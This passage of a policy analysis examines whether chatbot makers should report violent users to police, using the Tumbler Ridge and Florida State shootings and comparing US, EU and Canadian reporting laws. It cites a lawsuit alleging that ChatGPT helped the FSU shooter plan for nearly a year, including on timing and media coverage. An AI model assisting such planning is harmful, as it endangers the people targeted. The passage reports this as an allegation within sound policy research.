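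| Search for and seize weapons | Reasonable grounds to believe that she had weapons and that this was unsafe, and normally a warrant | Removal of the guns, then a hearing that could ban her from having any for up to five years |
| Seek an emergency weapons ban | A judge's order, which anyone could request | A ban of up to 30 days |
| Seek a peace bond | Reasonable fear that she would commit a serious violent offence, and the attorney general's consent | Court-ordered conditions, usually for up to a year |
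| Charge her with uttering threats | Words that she meant to intimidate someone or to be taken seriously | A prosecution |

Charging Van Rootselaar would have been the hardest of these to justify, because she had apparently typed her violent messages to a chatbot and not to a person. The weapons powers were more promising because police did not need to prove a crime to use them, and OpenAI's report, the mental health calls and the earlier seizure would have made a much stronger application together than separately. If the guns belonged to somebody else in the house, a court that had banned her from having weapons could also have restricted how the owner stored them.

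But removing the household's guns might not have prevented the attack. The RCMP said afterwards that it had never seized the main gun used at the school and did not know where the gun had come from. If she got it after June 2025, officers could not have taken it that month. A ban might have made it harder for her to get a gun, but she could still have got one illegally.

The eight-month gap also limits what one visit could have done. She might have told the officers that the mall scenarios were fiction, and an interview in June would not have revealed what she allegedly wrote to Bryant on Discord in August. Police would have needed to keep checking on her through the autumn. A small detachment that had dealt with the family before might have done so, but the deputies in Georgia did not prevent an attack 16 months after their visit.

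A referral about the second ChatGPT account might have been more useful. If the allegations and press reports about her later chats are right, it would have given police more recent and more specific evidence. Failing to recognise that a banned user had returned may therefore have missed a better chance to prevent the attack than the decision in June did.

British Columbia's claim that one telephone call "could have prevented" the shooting is reasonable, because a call would have given police a chance that they did not have. The size of the chance is another matter. Suppose a report had a 60% chance of prompting a serious inquiry, which then had a 50% chance of removing her access to guns or getting her lasting treatment. If either had a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the call would have had a 15% chance overall:

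60% × 50% × 50% = 15%

These figures are invented, but a 15% chance of saving eight lives is easily worth a telephone call. It would probably not be enough to win a lawsuit, because plaintiffs in California and British Columbia generally have to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. OpenAI could therefore have been wrong not to call the police and still not have to pay damages for that decision.

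### Florida State University: before the morning of the attack

Most of Ikner's published messages from before 17 April 2025 would not have met any threshold for reporting planned violence. He asked about far-right ideas and the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh, as many students, journalists and curious people do. Sending police to everyone who asked about McVeigh three times would produce an enormous number of useless visits.

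A woman wounded in the attack alleges in a lawsuit that the planning lasted longer, with ChatGPT helping Ikner for nearly a year, including with advice about timing and media coverage (Mealey's, *Injured Woman Claims ChatGPT Helped Plan Florida State Shooting*, 2026). If dated messages support this, OpenAI may have missed several chances to report him. The allegation should be fairly easy to check against the messages that prosecutors have released.

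Reporting Ikner's suicidal statements might have led police to intervene earlier. Under Florida's Baker Act, police can take someone for an involuntary examination of up to 72 hours if they have reason to believe that the person is mentally ill, needs an examination but cannot or will not agree to one, and is likely to cause serious harm to themselves or others in the near future. Ikner made his last suicidal statement the night before the shooting. If OpenAI had reported it and officers had found that he met these conditions, he might have been in hospital the next morning.

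Officers who visited him would also have had good reason to ask about guns. He is accused of using a former service weapon that belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. She might have locked it away if colleagues had told her that he was suicidal. Florida's red flag law lets police ask a court to take away a dangerous person's guns for up to a year, but there was little evidence that he was a danger to others, and the handgun was not his.

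This way of preventing the attack would be hard to turn into a general rule. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Police could not visit them all, and many of the people they did visit would only have needed someone to talk to. Ikner's statements look like an obvious warning now because of what happened the next day.

The warning was much clearer on the day of the attack. ArcaMax reported that two hours beforehand, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. His questions that morning, taken together, should have alarmed any reviewer, although a student worried about safety could have asked that one. A company with staff ready to act at once might have reached campus police before noon. Officers with his name and photograph could then have phoned his family, looked for his car and watched the student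 union.

The known referrals were much slower than that. Anthropic took days to report the San Francisco user, and Brazilian police needed three days after the ministry contacted them. A company could shorten the delay by having software alert police directly when a user asked such questions about a real place, but then officers would also respond to novelists, worried students and people testing the chatbot. With human review, preventing the FSU attack on the day would have required almost every step to succeed within two hours.

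### Measuring prevention

The number of reported users who had a weapon or a target would show how accurate OpenAI's referrals are, but not whether they prevent violence. To find that out, OpenAI would have to record when each message was sent, when it was reported and when officers first acted. It would also need to know whether officers removed a gun, arranged treatment, made an arrest or did nothing, and whether the person committed violence in the next two years. It should count an arrest as a police action and separately record any evidence that the person was preparing an attack.

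Researchers would still need to know what happens to similar people whom nobody reports. Leaving dangerous users unreported for an experiment would be unethical, but OpenAI's past decisions allow some comparison. Its reviewers have presumably banned many users who fell just short of the threshold for referral to police. An independent team with legal access to police records could compare them with users who only just met it. Violence in the unreported group would show how often the company had been too reluctant to report. Less violence among the reported users would suggest that referrals help.

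Researchers could also compare users whom OpenAI banned but did not report in 2025 with similar users whom it reports under its new criteria. They would have to allow for other changes, including better safeguards in ChatGPT and police taking such reports more seriously since Tumbler Ridge.

Either study would need many cases. If 2% of borderline users would commit serious violence without a report, and a report cut this to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At OpenAI's current rate, that is nearly three years of referrals, even if every one were a borderline case. Detecting an effect on mass shootings would take far longer because they are much rarer. Researchers could find out sooner whether reports reduce stalking, assaults and attempts to buy guns. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could also get an answer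 faster by combining their cases.

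## What a reporting law would have to settle

Good evidence on whether referrals prevent violence is years away, so legislators who want a reporting law will have to write one without it. They must decide which companies the law covers, whether those companies have to search for dangerous users or only report the ones they find, and how worrying a chat must be before they have to report it. They must also decide who receives a report and how quickly, what happens to a company that makes a mistake, whether the user ever finds out, and who checks the company's decisions.

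Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks a reporting provision is worth considering. But she told The Canadian Press (2026) soon after the Tumbler Ridge attack that "it's really hard to write this appropriately without all kinds of knock-on effects". Legislators can at least borrow from laws that already require companies to report other dangers.

### How US law handles child sexual abuse

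US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A service must report as soon as reasonably possible after it has actual knowledge of facts that point to a crime. The statute expressly does not require services to monitor their users or search their content.

A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. People generally cannot sue a service over a report it made, unless it acted maliciously, recklessly or with intentional misconduct.

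A duty to report can produce many reports even without a duty to search. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. The number of people reported is probably lower. OpenAI explained in an earlier child safety report that it may report the same user or file more than once, and that its totals include follow-up reports. NCMEC reviews the reports before passing them to the police.

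A law on violence could copy most of this, but it would require reports based on much the same kind of prediction that Congress left to companies' discretion, which is awkward for the law's supporters. A service must report an abuse image that someone has uploaded. If the facts only suggest that someone may be planning an offence involving such images, the service may report it but doesn't have to. One reason for the difference is that possessing an abuse image is already a crime, whereas Martin may have typed nothing illegal.

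### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If OpenAI searches Martin's chats for its own reasons and gives them to the police, prosecutors can normally use them as evidence. But if a statute ordered OpenAI to search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent, and the search would need a warrant or a recognised exception. No judge could issue a warrant for every ChatGPT user's chats, because a warrant requires specific grounds for suspicion.

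The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search even if the government only pressured the company to carry it out and didn't order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways gave their staff. Some of the federal rules only permitted the tests, but the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. A law that gave legal immunity only to companies that scanned their users' chats could bring those scans under the Fourth Amendment too.

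The Court upheld the railway tests because they served a special need for safety. A state might defend compulsory chat scanning in the same way, but that defence is weaker when the purpose of the scanning is to tell the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court rejected the special-need defence for a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police.

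The child-abuse law avoids the problem by letting companies decide whether to search. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted as government agents when they investigated a user and reported him. Federal law required the reports but not the searches, and both companies had their own reasons to keep child abuse off their services. A law requiring OpenAI to report users who appear to be planning violence would have a good chance of surviving the same challenge if it covered only those OpenAI found through voluntary monitoring.

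A reporting law would have to settle whether company staff must read a flagged chat before the police do. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known abuse images and reported them, but no Google employee had looked at them. A police officer opened the files without a warrant, and the Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Sending flagged chats straight from a classifier to the police would be faster than human review, but prosecutors could lose the evidence. A law requiring staff to read every serious flag might not solve the problem, because the state would then be compelling that part of the search.

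If a court found that the state had compelled an illegal search, prosecutors could lose the chats as evidence, and perhaps a gun that officers found because of them. The first cases might survive, because US courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute that a court later strikes down. The police would already have visited Martin before a court excluded the evidence, so the law might still prevent a shooting. But it could be hard to convict someone who had been preparing one.

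This is why bank reporting, which Marple wants chatbot makers to imitate, is a risky model. US banks must both monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones. This does not breach the Fourth Amendment because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no protected privacy interest in their bank's records. In 2018 the Court refused to extend that reasoning to mobile phone location history, and people tell chatbots things that no location record would show.

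Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects people against unreasonable searches. A law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary, according to the legal statement on the online safety bill in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). A law requiring AI companies to search every Canadian user's chats would be hard to defend under that test.

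### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union already has a broad duty to report threats to life. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. It must also give them all the relevant information it has.

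The Act does not mention chatbots, and the EU's highest court has not decided whether Article 18 covers them. ChatGPT keeps a user's messages so the user can return to them, which looks like hosting. OpenAI could argue that the storage is incidental, because people use ChatGPT for the replies, which OpenAI's own model writes.

OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* weakens any claim that the Act does not apply to the company at all. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary published it under Articles 15 and 24, and Article 24 concerns online platforms and search engines. But the Act can apply to part of a company's business without applying to its users' private chats. It probably does cover saved chats, though a company could still contest that.

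If Article 18 does cover chatbots, it sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's, because a company must report on suspicion even if the danger is not imminent. The company must also report to the right country. French police learned of the man they arrested in Strasbourg through the FBI, whereas Article 18 would have required his chatbot's maker to inform the French authorities itself.

Like the American child-abuse law, the Digital Services Act rules out a general obligation to monitor, so it also gives companies a reason not to look, since they only have to report what they find.

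### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government considered a duty to report before it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. That spring The Logic, a Canadian business news site, wrote that the coming bill might require AI companies to report suspected imminent violence. In its survey of subscribers, 77% supported such a requirement, although nearly all had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy.

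The bill does not impose that duty. Section 17 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada directs a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires a company to search proactively for harmful content.

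That threshold is very low. In Canadian criminal law, reasonable grounds to suspect something require a reasonable possibility, while reasonable grounds to believe it require a probability. The bill requires only suspicion of a risk. Martin's grievance, his gun and his question about the evening shift would easily be enough, even without a date or declared plan. The Commission could recommend reporting only the more serious of these cases, and it would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

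The chatbot part of the bill doesn't require companies to follow the guidelines. But section 52 requires them to adopt any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. Read literally, that would let the government order companies to call the police without going back to Parliament. A company could object that Parliament had dealt with police reports separately, in section 17, and chosen guidelines.

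Other duties in the bill are binding. If a user expresses such an intention, or talks of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that this could expose private conversations to the police, because the RCMP might count as a crisis service. But section 51 does not require the chatbot to share the user's chats with the service.

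Each company must also give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan has to include the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, as well as how many notifications it made, which forces it notified and in what circumstances. The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by saying it has none. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the requirement as a duty to publish policies and statistics in place of a duty to act.

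The bill is still some way from becoming law. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist reported that the House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November, and criticised the government for leaving dozens of important questions to future regulations. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. Even if the bill passes quickly, DLA Piper expects that bringing all its provisions into force could take years.

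#### British Columbia's request

British Columbia wants a binding rule. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in June that the online safety bill did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In a B.C. government statement later that month, she was still asking for a national threshold for when and how social media and chatbot companies notify the police of "credible threats of violence or self-harm".

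Including self-harm, as her request does, would greatly increase the number of reports. Each week, a million or more ChatGPT users show signs of possible suicidal planning. If even one in a hundred of them met the threshold, OpenAI would make at least 10,000 reports a week worldwide, compared with about 15 now, and most would concern suicide rather than violence against others.

In April Sharma said British Columbia would follow Manitoba in setting up its own regulatory regime if Ottawa did not protect children from social media and chatbots, CFJC Today's *Feds need to bring in social media and AI protections for kids* (2026) reported. The province already requires hospitals to tell the police about gunshot wounds, so a provincial duty to report danger would not be new. Only Ottawa can change the criminal law, and in September Sharma asked it to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability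 for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### States and Congress

The best-known American chatbot laws, in California and New York, require the makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Neither law requires a company to tell the police about a user who may attack someone else.

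A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they discover a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents as events such as a developer losing control of a model or someone stealing it, so Martin's messages would not qualify.

The GUARD Act, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage suicide or imminent violence. As introduced, it would create a duty not to assist, as Florida's proposed criminal penalties would, but no duty to report. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

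Some American proposals would make referrals harder. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for state legislators from a US privacy group, would bar companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant. This ban would outlaw the referrals OpenAI makes now unless it included an exception for emergencies. The bill would also require companies to publish safety figures, and legislators could adopt that part without the ban.

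#### Federal action against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose or report information. A state law requiring companies to report violent users would be an obvious candidate for the list.

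An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress would have to override the law. The order also called for a federal statute that would override many state AI laws but spare those that protect children. A state could try to qualify for that exception by limiting its law to users under 18 or threats against schools, but the law would then leave out Martin and most domestic violence.

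The California and New York laws do not require companies to report violent users, so a federal move to block those laws would not remove any such requirement. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a future state law could not order a company to send police a user's messages outside an emergency, and the law's threshold for reporting would have to be close to OpenAI's present one. Congress could remove this limit by adding an exception to the Act, as it did for reports to NCMEC.

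### Comparing the designs

The table sets these models beside each other. The column for Bill C-34 covers only its rules for chatbots.

| Choice | US child-abuse law | EU Article 18 | Canada's Bill C-34 | US bank reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to search | No | No general duty | No | Yes |
| Duty to report | Yes | Yes | No, only guidelines | Yes |
| Threshold | Actual knowledge of an apparent crime | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | Reason to suspect a crime, usually involving at least $5,000 |
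| Recipient | NCMEC | Police or judicial authorities in the country concerned | RCMP | A US Treasury bureau |
| Deadline | As soon as reasonably possible | Promptly | Left to the guidelines | Usually 30 days |
| Protection for mistaken reports | Broad, with exceptions for malice and recklessness | None in Article 18 | None in the chatbot rules | Very broad |
| Penalty for not reporting | Up to $1 million | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | None for ignoring the guidelines | Fines, and prison for wilful offences |

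#### Which companies

Companies have a strong interest in how a law defines a chatbot. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state safety bills to exempt some of their main products. Bill C-34 would cover services with a minimum number of users, set by regulation, and the government could add smaller services that posed a significant risk. Including smaller services is sensible because a duty on ChatGPT alone would encourage dangerous users to move to a service nobody monitors. No reporting law can reach someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer, since no company sees those chats.

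A law also has to treat private messages consistently. Bill C-34 exempts the private messaging features of social media services from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots. If Van Rootselaar's alleged Discord messages to Bryant were private, Discord would have had no duties over them under the bill, while OpenAI would have had several over her less explicit chats. The difference is defensible if chatbots can themselves encourage violence, but it makes less sense for a rule about telling the police what a user has said.

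#### Recipient and deadline

A clearinghouse like NCMEC could help with violent threats because its staff could learn which companies send useless reports, spot the same user on two services, and find the right local police force. But most reports of abuse images concern something that has already happened, whereas police may have only hours to act on a violent threat. Naming a national police force as the recipient is simpler, though the RCMP would still have to forward reports about users in cities such as Toronto, which have their own police.

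When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. Under the American child-abuse law and Article 18, the time to report starts when a company knows of a danger or becomes aware of it, so a company could leave a flag unread for a week and still comply by reporting promptly after reading it. If the time started when software raised the flag, the company would have to hire enough reviewers to keep up, or send the police unread chats. California's 24 hours would be a reasonable limit if it ran from when a trained reviewer judged a user dangerous. Anthropic's slow report about the San Francisco user might have missed that deadline.

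#### Honest mistakes and penalties

CIGI also expects a legal duty to lead to defensive reporting. Banks are a good example of this, because the law protects a bank that files a needless report and can punish one that fails to file. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2023.

The child-abuse law penalises only knowing and wilful failures, so a company that honestly misjudges a case does not face a fine. A law on violence could go further and protect any decision that a trained reviewer made in good faith and recorded, whether or not the company called the police. Victims' families would object that this protects OpenAI's decision in June 2025. Lawmakers could meet this objection by protecting only companies that had followed their own reviewers' recommendation.

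Bill C-34 allows penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines of up to $20 million or 5%. According to DLA Piper, a company can defend itself by showing that it took proper care. The bill doesn't require companies to call the police, so they would be penalized for other failures, such as not interrupting a dangerous conversation or not filing a safety plan.

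#### Telling the user

Bill C-34 forbids social media companies from mentioning any report to the police when they tell users what happened to flagged content. Its chatbot rules do not address whether companies may tell users about such a report. Canada's current privacy law requires companies to notify the person promptly after an emergency disclosure, which could alert someone dangerous before officers arrive.

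But a novelist who never learned of a report could not correct the police file. Delaying notice would deal with both problems. US law already lets courts postpone notice of some government demands for stored data by up to 90 days at a time. A reporting law could require notice after 90 days unless the police persuaded a judge to extend the delay.

#### Outside checks

The Commission would audit companies for compliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. BLG's *Canada moves to regulate online safety* (2026) explains that the same body would oversee data protection under a companion privacy bill, C-36. One regulator could then check both whether a company had reported enough people and whether it had disclosed more people's information than it should have.

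Nobody else could check the reports properly. The public version of a safety plan must leave out the circumstances in which a company notified the police. Researchers accredited by the Commission could obtain other data from companies, but not that information. There are good reasons to keep the details of a live investigation secret, but those reasons are much weaker for a case the police closed two years ago. The bill never makes those details available for research.

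### June 2025 under two of these designs

If Canada had adopted the wording of Article 18 before June 2025, applied it to chatbots and made the RCMP the recipient of reports, OpenAI would probably have had to inform the RCMP promptly and hand over Van Rootselaar's relevant chats. OpenAI's staff had read the chats, and some employees saw warning signs of real violence, so they had, almost by definition, the suspicion that triggers the duty to report.

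O'Leary's explanation would not have been enough under Article 18, which does not require imminent danger. OpenAI's best defence would have been that its leaders did not share the suspicion, or did not think an attack likely. Article 18 does not specify whose opinion counts when employees disagree. A Canadian version could settle this by making the duty depend on the judgement of the trained reviewer who read the chats.

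The same rule would not have covered her second account if OpenAI did not know about it, because Article 18 does not require companies to search for banned users who return.

If Bill C-34 had been in force, ChatGPT would have had to stop and direct Van Rootselaar to a crisis service with a human available if she told it that she intended to kill people. If she only asked about scenarios in a shopping mall, OpenAI could have argued that she had expressed no intention, and the conversation might have continued.

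The Commission's guidelines would probably have advised OpenAI to notify the RCMP. An automated flag for gun violence, a reported real location and the alarm of trained staff together amount to a reasonable possibility of a risk. But OpenAI could have read the guidelines, decided not to call and faced no penalty.

The regulator might never have heard about that decision. A safety plan must count the notifications a company made, but not those its staff recommended and its managers refused. The committee could change this with a short amendment requiring companies to tell the Commission about each refusal within a few days. Under that rule, someone outside OpenAI would have known about Van Rootselaar in the summer of 2025, if the families are right about what the investigators recommended. The Commission would also need the power to pass the case to the RCMP.
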